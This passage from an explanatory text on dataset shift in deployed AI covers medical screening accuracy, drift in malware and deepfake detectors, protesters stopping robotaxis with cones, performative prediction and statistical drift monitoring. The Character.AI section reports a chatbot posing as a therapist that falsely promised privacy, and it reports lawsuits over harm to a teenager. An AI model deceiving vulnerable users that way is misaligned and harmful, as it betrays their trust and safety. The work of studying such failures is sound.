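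More recent results from India show that the system rejects images from older patients more often. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, after the system had screened more than 600,000 people there. The system rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. About a third of the sample was over 60. If that share rose to two-thirds at a clinic, the rejection rate would rise from 21% to about 27%, even with the same cameras and software.

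The system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease on the images it accepted. Only 3.7% of patients with gradable images had severe disease, so only about half of the system's positive results (50.7%) were correct. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or its sister company Verily, accept these false positives in exchange for missing very few cases. The system underrated four patients with severe disease, but still rated them ill enough for a referral. The study included only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably left out some of the hardest ones. Every maker should still publish this kind of check, and the team believed theirs was the first on this scale for an approved eye-disease AI.

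### Other hospitals, later years and different users

Researchers have known for years that models lose accuracy when they move to new settings. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, lists older examples. A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital that serves poorer patients.

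Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) measured such a move in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, using records of 216,536 intensive-care stays from two American datasets and one Swiss one. Of 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output, seven differed by a medium or large amount between the two American datasets, while 16 to 18 did between an American dataset and the Swiss one. A network trained on one American dataset had an AUC of 0.676 on Swiss patients, compared with 0.748 for the same kind of network trained on all the available Swiss training data.

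A hospital that is new to AI may not have enough records to train its own model. With only 5% of the Swiss training data, the locally trained network scored 0.567, well below the imported one. The imported model was the better choice at first but the worse one later, so a hospital should revisit the decision as its own records accumulate. Fine-tuning, a common way to adjust an existing model with local data, consistently did worse than the other methods the team tried. These tests used past records, so they don't show how any of the models would have affected doctors and patients.

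Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in everyday use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. Kopanitsa looked at AUC and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. A model can lose calibration without losing AUC, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and doubling every predicted risk leaves that ranking the same.

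All four systems performed worse than they had in validation. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in AUC. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. The two can be hard to separate, because when a hospital fills up with very sick people, nurses also record things later and skip some measurements. Kopanitsa also excluded systems whose operators often retrained them or changed their thresholds, so hospitals that maintain their models may see smaller declines.

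A change of users can matter as much as a change of patients. The supplement describes a test of a commercial program for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, on the same lesions before and after they were marked with a surgical pen. The program's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking. Finlayson and colleagues note that dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark lesions at different rates. A hospital can train its staff to photograph the skin before they draw on it, but the maker of a consumer app has much less control over how people use it.

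### Character.AI's young users

Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers in 2021, let people create and talk to chatbot characters. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré reports that the characters acted as friends, therapists and romantic partners for young users. State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors.

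Teenagers were within the declared domain. The company claimed that its service was safe from the age of 13, as Harrison Dupré notes in a second article for the news site Futurism. It declared almost nothing about what the service was for, because the founders had said openly that users should decide that themselves. Emotional support was therefore neither an intended use nor an excluded one.

Some of the characters presented themselves as professionals. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared private. The company later put users' conversations up for sale.

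In late 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that it had sexually and emotionally abused her son through its chatbots and so caused his death. More families sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, but by then the company had known for more than a year that some families blamed its product for grave harm to their children.

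The company narrowed the domain in 2025 by ending open-ended conversations for users under 18. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling these steps "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 it also announced measures to direct users expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm towards help, which amounts to designing for a use it had never declared. An age limit depends on knowing who is under 18, and a teenager who gives a false birth date is recorded as an adult. The count of 2.1 million minors' accounts doesn't show how many of their owners could still reach an open-ended chat.

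Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction for the brand, the apps and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still had to go to a court hearing in December.

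Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the buyer's opening offer of $10 million came with no privacy limits. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s.

The service is to continue, so the buyer will become its maker. The product's most important limit, the age limit, is a policy that the previous owner adopted in 2025. Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to the same safety standards, but the new owner could relax the age limit unless a law, a settlement or a court order requires it.

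### Does common use become part of the domain?

Doctors sometimes use a medical product for a purpose its label doesn't cover, which is called off-label use. Consumers do something similar when they use an entertainment chatbot as a therapist. If enough people do this, the use is part of the encountered domain. People disagree about whether the maker should also have to treat it as part of the declared domain, and therefore test and support it.

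The argument for counting foreseeable uses as well as the written purpose is that people are harmed in the conditions they actually encounter. A maker that runs its software on its own servers can usually see how people use it, and it benefits from their business. If only the written purpose counted, a company could describe its product narrowly, let people use it broadly and blame them when something went wrong. The argument is especially strong for Character.AI, which would struggle to claim that therapy was unforeseeable because it left the purpose to its users and hosted characters that called themselves therapists.

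On the other hand, a declaration is supposed to be a promise backed by evidence. If popularity alone could widen it, users could commit a maker to something nobody had tested, and other people would read the new wording as approval. Stating that a chatbot is "for emotional support" would probably attract more vulnerable users before anyone knew whether it helped them. Off-label use can also be good medicine, such as when a child has a rare disease and nobody has tested any device on children. If makers were held responsible for every such use, they might block it.

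The US rule on intended use and the EU AI Act's category of reasonably foreseeable misuse both fall between these two positions. Both take common use into account, but common use alone does not change the declaration.

The objections are convincing reasons not to rewrite the declaration automatically, but they don't justify leaving it unchanged. A maker that learns of a common undeclared use should have to either test and declare it or take real steps to prevent it. Character.AI chose prevention for under-18s, but only after families had sued.

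It is harder to say how common a use must be before the maker has to choose. A percentage is a poor guide for a product with 21 million accounts, because one account in a thousand is still 21,000 accounts. The severity of the possible harm should count for more. A maker can safely ignore thousands of people who ask an entertainment chatbot for recipes, but it should act if a few hundred rely on the chatbot in a suicidal crisis.

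## When people adapt to the system

Some changes happen only because an AI system is in use, unlike Hologic's update to its mammography machines, which the company would have made whether or not hospitals used AI to read the images. When a bank starts using AI to screen payments for fraud, thieves have a new reason to find out which payments get through.

The formula for a locked model's expected error needs one change to cover this. The distribution of inputs and right answers now depends on the model f:

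R(f) = Σ P<sub>f</sub>(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The developer collected its test data before anyone had encountered the system, so the data can't show how people will respond to it. Those responses also tend to change the error rate in one direction. A new scanner may make an AI's mistakes more or less common by chance, but an opponent makes them more common by looking for inputs that cause mistakes and using them again.

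Suppose a filter misses 1% of ordinary malicious apps and 60% of an unusual type, which makes up 1% of the malicious apps in the test data. Its overall miss rate in the test is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 1.6%. Attackers notice what gets through, and soon half of all malicious apps are of the unusual type. The miss rate is now 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%, about 19 times the rate in the test, even though the test was accurate when the maker ran it.

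This usually happens in a cycle. The maker releases the system, opponents try things until something works, and other people copy what worked. The maker collects and labels examples, retrains the model and releases it, and the opponents start again. The maker is often slower because it has to notice the problem before fixing it. In a regulated field, it may also have to file a new application before retraining unless it has a pre-approved plan. Labelling is slow too. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 new apps reach the Google Play store each day, while an average company can review about 80 by hand.

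### Malware detectors

Malware is malicious software, and by the late 2010s researchers were reporting almost perfect scores for detecting it on Android phones. They often used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Published F1 scores for malware detectors reached 0.99, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic tests had inflated them. Researchers often mixed apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets, so a detector could train on apps newer than those it was tested on. Malware also comes in families of close variants, and a random split tends to put members of the same family in both sets.

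The team collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors. When the team split the apps randomly into training and test sets, the detectors' F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When it trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. The higher scores measured how well a detector recognises malware from a period covered by its training data, which doesn't help someone installing an app today.

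Pendlebury and colleagues then measured how much retraining would help. Each month they labelled some of the new apps, choosing the ones the detector was least sure about, and retrained it. They summarised the results with a metric called area under time (AUT), which is roughly the average monthly score over N months:

AUT(F1, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (F1<sub>k</sub> + F1<sub>k+1</sub>)/2

| Apps labelled over 24 months | AUT, first detector | AUT, second detector |
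|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

A company that can review 80 apps a day would need nine days to label 709 apps and about 900 days to label all of them, which is longer than the two years of the test. Much of the improvement comes from the first few hundred labels. But even with every app labelled, neither detector matched its score from the random split.

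*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers a longer period, with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. One detector trained on apps from 2013 had an average F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 onwards. A better method retrained every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps, but its F1 still fell from 0.96 to 0.71.

Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones since 2013, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. This suggests that attackers were not the only cause of the detectors' decline. The first detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, much less than its F1 did. It could still rank apps fairly well, so an outdated threshold may explain part of the drop in F1, as it did for Google's breast-screening AI in London.

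However, these experiments leave out the most worrying part of the cycle, in which malware writers see the results of a detector in everyday use and respond. The researchers ran their detectors on stored apps, so no malware writer could do this.

*Moirae* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a system of AI agents that judges apps by running them, with no training on older labelled malware. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector's fell from 92% to 62%. The system still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. These results may also overstate its accuracy if the AI models behind the agents learned from material published after 2021, because they may have already read about the malware in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues warned about this kind of mistake.

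### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake is a video, recording or image generated or altered with AI, often to show a real person doing something they never did. Deepfake detectors have the same problem as malware detectors, and the material they classify changes even faster.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that was circulating online. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists at first. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Trained labellers decided what was fake, tracing original sources where they could, and left out anything they couldn't classify.

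The open-source detectors did badly. One video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63, and one audio detector's fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video fall is about 41% when calculated from the scores in their table. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The team estimated that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time.

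These numbers probably come from harder material than is typical on social media, because people mostly submit what they can't judge for themselves. The labellers also relied partly on commercial detectors for some of the audio, which inflates the commercial detectors' audio score.

When the team retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the first video detector's AUC rose to 0.82 and the audio detector's to 0.91. The experiment shows that fresh data helps, but because both parts of the collection came from 2024, it doesn't show how well the retrained detectors would identify fakes made a year later.

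In September 2026, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues) tested nine recent detectors on 2,420 videos from seven new video generators and 271 real videos, each showing one person speaking. The detector that scored best on an older benchmark fell from an AUC of 0.94 there to 0.50 on the new videos, where the best score was 0.70. People recognised only 52.6% of the fakes. Fake still images are no easier to detect. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62 on modern AI images, and no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%.

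All nine video detectors had been trained on a dataset published in 2019, and Shykula and colleagues blame much of the failure on that. They retrained one detector on videos from one new generator at a time and tested it on all seven. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with one generator, hardly changed with another, and fell to 0.72 with a third. A maker that retrains its detector on whatever fakes are available could therefore make it worse.

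All of this can happen without an opponent who studies detectors, because companies that make video generators want realistic video, which is harder to detect. Some detectors may also never have been good. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points to evidence that much of the apparent progress came from detectors learning quirks of a particular dataset instead of signs of forgery. If so, some of the drop in performance on new material comes from a weakness that was already there, and the remedy is a better test as well as newer data.

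### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, a group opposed to robotaxis, Safe Street Rebel, found that it could disable a Waymo or Cruise car without any technical skill by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports that there were dozens of incidents over a few months and that a car would stay where it was until someone removed the cone.

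The group opposed the use of the city as a testing ground and wanted to influence a decision by California's Public Utilities Commission on whether to allow more of the cars. The commission was due to hold a hearing on 13 July, and the group asked people to tell the companies what they thought "with a cone", according to Government Technology's *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?* The commission moved the hearing to 10 August. On the night of 8 July, a Mission Local reporter followed four members on bicycles to three cars on their fourth outing in a week.

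Stopping was the safe response, because driving on with a large object on the bonnet would be more dangerous. The protesters used that precaution to block the service. A company couldn't have learned about this tactic from years of recorded driving, because nobody had a reason to put cones on ordinary cars.

The cones are also hard to describe in an ODD. A cone beside a lane closure is an ordinary part of a city street, and ISO's taxonomy has categories for roadworks, weather and traffic, but it has no obvious category for residents' opposition to the cars.

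### Predictions that change the outcome

People also adapt to AI systems without trying to defeat them. Suppose a hospital model predicts that 30% of a group of patients will fall, and 30% would fall without extra help. Nurses see the prediction and help those patients walk, so only 15% fall, which makes the prediction look wrong.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem mathematically in 2020 as performative prediction, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. They call a prediction performatively stable if it matches the outcomes people get after acting on it.

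In the hospital, suppose nurses give more help when the predicted risk p is higher, so that the share of patients who fall is 0.30 − 0.5p. If the maker keeps retraining the model on the latest results, its predictions go from 30% to 15%, then 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, and eventually settle at 20%. When the model predicts 20%, the nurses give just enough help that 20% of patients fall, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

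If the nurses instead helped only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the model's predictions would never settle. It would predict 30%, the nurses would help, and 15% would fall. After retraining it would predict 15%, the nurses would stop helping, and 30% would fall again. Someone who looked only at the data could easily mistake the changing fall rate for a change in the patients.

A stable prediction can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank predicts that half of a group of borrowers will default, so it charges them high interest, and the interest causes half of them to default. If it had predicted 5% and charged less, only 5% would have defaulted. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, so calibration checks alone would not reveal that the first leaves the borrowers much worse off and is less informative about any one of them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social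 Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be well calibrated in the world it helps to create and still have the highest possible error there.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

An AI system can also change the people who use it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

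*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors used to such a system worked without it. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

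Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used AI, the rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than before its introduction, though that difference could be due to chance.

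Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the team adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination was almost the same before and after.

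The replies were mostly about what the fall means. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" because doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and may turn their attention to something else. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

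Later evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), another letter, discusses three years of data from Japan, where doctors kept improving at finding adenomas without AI, which counts against deskilling. But the doctors also found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination when they worked without the AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. The study was also observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

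The Polish result justifies a trial, but it is too weak to show that AI makes doctors worse. Hospitals should still take the possibility seriously when they plan for failures. Michigan's committee could turn off its sepsis alerts because staff could still look for sepsis themselves, but switching off a tool that has been in use for ten years may not restore the earlier standard of care.

### What a declaration can say about opponents

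A maker can limit an operating domain to rain below 2.5 mm an hour, but it can't set a similar limit on how determined people are to defeat the system. Instead, it can describe the threat it assumed, give a deadline for reviewing the declaration, or leave opponents out.

Leaving them out makes a declaration broader than it looks. Under ISO's rule that a broad term covers everything within it, a declaration that a tool "detects AI-generated video" covers every video generator, including those released later.

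The maker of a deepfake detector could describe the threat it assumes by listing the generators it tested the detector on and their versions. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that people should judge a detector by its weakest relevant environment as well as by its average. For example, one detector tested by Shykula and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.62 across the generators, but 0.93 on one and 0.27 on another.

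Users can't check such a list against what is in front of them. A driver can see that it is raining, but a journalist with a suspicious video doesn't know whether a generator made it, let alone which one. Opponents can also read the list and learn what the maker didn't test.

A review date is easier to use, because anyone can tell when it has passed. A maker could publish its detector's AUT for the 12 months after the training data ends and promise nothing beyond that. The choice of period can change which detector looks better. Pendlebury and colleagues found that one malware detector beat another for the first few months but did worse over two years. The date is still partly a guess, since a much better video generator could appear a week after the review.

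Makers of malware and deepfake detectors should state both the threat they assume and a review date, because each compensates for some of the other's weaknesses. A breast-screening AI needs these far less, because hardly anyone gains by fooling it. A review date would do little to stop people from disabling a robotaxi with a traffic cone. It would be more useful for the operator to state that people might interfere with the car, where it will stop if they do, and how soon someone will come to move it.

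## How a shift is detected

Some shifts are easy to notice, such as a traffic cone on a car's bonnet, but most show up only in figures that somebody has to collect and compare, such as the monthly recall rates in Grampian.

Anyone who sets up a monitor has to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, how large a difference should raise an alarm, and who investigates. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which are often unavailable while a system is running, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs or outputs as a stand-in for accuracy.

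| Monitor | What it measures | What it compares this with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Speed, rain, position | Limits in the declaration | Any condition without a sensor or a written limit |
| Single inputs | One image or record | The training data | A change in the mix of ordinary inputs |
| Batches | Many recent inputs or outputs | A reference batch | A change in the right answers |
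| Performance | Outputs and confirmed answers | Accuracy in earlier tests | Recent changes, because answers arrive late |

### Checks of stated conditions

The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading with a written limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design one for a self-parking car. They define each condition by a numerical range. Light rain is less than 0.25 cm an hour, the same limit as in ISO's example, and the worst class of fog is visibility below 60 metres. As the car drives, a statistical model uses the sensor readings to estimate how far to trust the car's object detector in those conditions.

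The pair also used an algorithm to refine the limits using simulated drives, with odd results. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, but another, for the same light and visibility, allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy. An engineer should review such rules before they are used in a car.

A monitor can check only what it has data on. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It checks, for example, that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted by no more than 10 degrees to either side. The declared domain also requires clear daylight, but the dataset held no weather readings, so a foggy image taken at the right distance and angle would pass.

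### Checks of single inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that don't resemble the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and how varied the pixels are. Their monitor rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in almost all the training images.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then measure how similar the list is to the average for the training images, and flag the image if the similarity is more than three standard deviations from normal.

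In one test, the detector had to pick out CT images that slice the body lengthwise instead of across. A network that had learned from labelled examples of both flagged 98% of the lengthwise images, while one that had learned without labels flagged 1.4%. The first network also flagged about 15% of the correct images, so if one image in a hundred is wrong, staff would get about 15 false flags for every true one. The task was easier with chest X-rays, where the team's detector caught about 98% of other kinds of image, such as bone X-rays, without having seen examples of them. Few real shifts are as obvious as the difference between a knee and a chest, however.

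Dario and colleagues combined their two monitors with a third, which compares values inside the model with those from its correct detections. For every 1,000 ordinary test images, the model made a mistake on 202, and the three monitors together caught 97 of these. They also rejected 311 of the 798 images that the model had got right. The team concludes that monitors like these still reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems. This seems right, because a pilot who loses the runway detector on two in five of the images it reads correctly will soon stop relying on it.

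### A two-sample test

A two-sample test compares whole batches of inputs, so it can detect a change in their mix that checking inputs one at a time can't reveal. For example, if a clinic starts photographing mostly people over 60, each photograph may still resemble many in the training data.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common one. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI scores from a reference month and 100 from the past week. For every score z, it works out what share of each batch is at or below z. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

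D = max |F<sub>ref</sub>(z) − F<sub>new</sub>(z)|

| Score | Reference scores at or below it | Recent scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 35% | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 54% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 76% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 91% | 0.06 |

Suppose no other score has a wider gap, so D is 0.21. For batches of n and m scores, the hospital should raise an alarm if D is greater than about

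1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

This threshold gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With two batches of 100, the threshold is 0.19, and the hospital's gap exceeds it, so the hospital has detected a shift. With two batches of 50, the threshold is 0.27, and the same gap would be too small to count as a shift. With two batches of 10,000, the threshold is only 0.019, so a gap of two percentage points would raise an alarm even if it made no difference to any patient.

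An image has too many pixels for the test to work well on each one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of methods using small pictures of digits and objects, which they altered by rotating them, adding noise or removing some of the images in one class. The best method overall was to run the test on the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data, so a hospital could use the model it already has. Averaged over all the alterations, this method detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 10,000 images, it detected only about half of the small shifts.

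Medical images gave better results. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of retinas from California. They trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy and then simulated shifts, for example by keeping only the photographs of merely adequate quality. Their best detector was a second neural network trained to tell reference images from recent ones. If it does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the two sets must differ.

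With 500 training images and 500 test images from each batch, this detector caught every shift in image quality and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases, but it needed 30,000 training images to catch a shift to only women 79% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's outputs did worse on most shifts, but it needs no training on new images, so a maker could start using it sooner.

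### A control chart

A two-sample test takes one look at two batches. A control chart follows a figure over time, and the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at catching small changes that persist. Zamzmi and colleagues give its formula as a pair of running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

S<sup>+</sup><sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sup>+</sup><sub>i−1</sub> + x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> − k)

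S<sup>−</sup><sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sup>−</sup><sub>i−1</sub> − x<sub>i</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub> − k)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the latest reading, μ<sub>0</sub> is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when either total passes a threshold h. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of readings under normal conditions.

Suppose an AI normally flags 10% of patients each week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then k is 0.5 and h is 4. A scanner update after week 2 slightly raises this share.

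| Week | Patients flagged | Reading − 10 − 0.5 | Total for rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.2% | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.6% | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11.2% | +0.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 12.0% | +1.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.4% | +0.9 | 4.2 |

The total passes 4 in week 6, four weeks after the update. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a reading reaches 13%, three standard deviations above normal, would not have raised one.

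Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 168 readings and takes about 8 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation. With weekly readings, a false alarm would occur about every three years, which most hospitals could tolerate. Raising h to 5σ cuts false alarms to about one in 465 readings and increases the delay only to about 10 readings.

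Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT images a day. After a month, they raised the share of wrongly sliced images from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later. The daily average did not cross the three-sigma line until day 37, and it then returned to normal, so staff might have dismissed the crossing. The detector had learned from examples of wrongly sliced images, so an unfamiliar problem would probably take longer to detect. When the team added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, the chart caught the change but raised several false alarms beforehand.

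This work is part of a wider FDA research programme. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists projects on unfamiliar inputs, on drift and performance, and on evaluating models across several hospitals. Sahiner (2024) applied CUSUM charts directly to the performance of diagnostic software, using simulations and filtered mammograms. Prathapan presented AIM-CU, an FDA tool that calculates a chart's settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept and estimates how long detection will take.

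### Harmless drift and hidden harm

A detected shift may do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly split into training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. The evidence for this difference was overwhelming, but it hardly affected the classifier's performance. Similarly, Koch's model had a sensitivity of 66% for both women and men, so if a clinic began to see only women, the shift would be real but there would be little reason to expect the model to miss a larger share of disease.

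Some shifts improve a model's performance in one respect. Koch's model caught 82% of the retinopathy that needed referral in patients with other eye diseases, compared with 58% in patients without them, though it made more mistakes overall. The test for a shift raises the same alarm whether patients are better or worse off.

Dario and colleagues' input monitor made both kinds of error. In thick simulated fog, the runway model was right on 707 of every 1,000 images, but the monitor rejected 666 of those. Under medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 386 images, and the monitor caught only 60 of these mistakes. Most of the images it missed still had brightness, colour, edges and variety within their usual ranges.

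Better image measurements might have detected the blur, but no input monitor can detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as a new rule about bus lanes or a new guideline on which patients count as ill.

An alarm about a change in inputs is therefore a reason to check some of the model's answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the inputs that look most unlike the reference data and testing the model on those. In their experiments, this meant labeling only one in a hundred to one in a thousand images. This is a good way to find out whether a detected shift is harmful, but it doesn't help if the inputs never looked unusual.

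### Measuring performance directly

Comparing a model's outputs with confirmed answers avoids this guesswork, but it can take a very long time. Suppose a clinic wants to notice if a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.645 and 0.84:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

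The clinic needs 69 patients confirmed to have the disease. The tool should catch about 62 of them if nothing has changed and about 55 if its sensitivity has fallen to 80%. If 1% of patients have the disease, the clinic must see about 6,900 patients to find that many cases, which takes about seven years at 1,000 patients a year.

The clinic would need about 250 cases, or 25 years, to detect a fall in sensitivity to 85%. It would need 69 years to detect a fall to 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients and has the same disease rate. No tool, scanner or population stays the same for that long, so a small clinic cannot realistically monitor sensitivity on its own.

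By counting flags instead, the clinic can detect a rise in the share of patients flagged from 5% to 12.6%, with the same error rates, using only about 70 patients of any kind, or less than four weeks' worth. This makes the simple count worth having, even though it can't show whether the extra flags are correct.

Pooling cases from ten such clinics would cut the seven years to about eight months. But pooling hides a problem that affects only one clinic, such as errors caused by a new scanner. An overall figure can also hide poor performance in a subgroup, as *TRIAGE* (2026) warns. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% for a tenth of the people with the disease, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%.

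The clinic also has to find the patients the tool missed. If doctors order further tests only for people the tool flags, every confirmed case will be one the tool caught, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. A missed cancer may be found only years later, when it causes symptoms. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) argues that this delay makes ordinary control charts unsuitable for breast screening, and instead proposes comparing histograms of the AI's results with a well-understood reference distribution.

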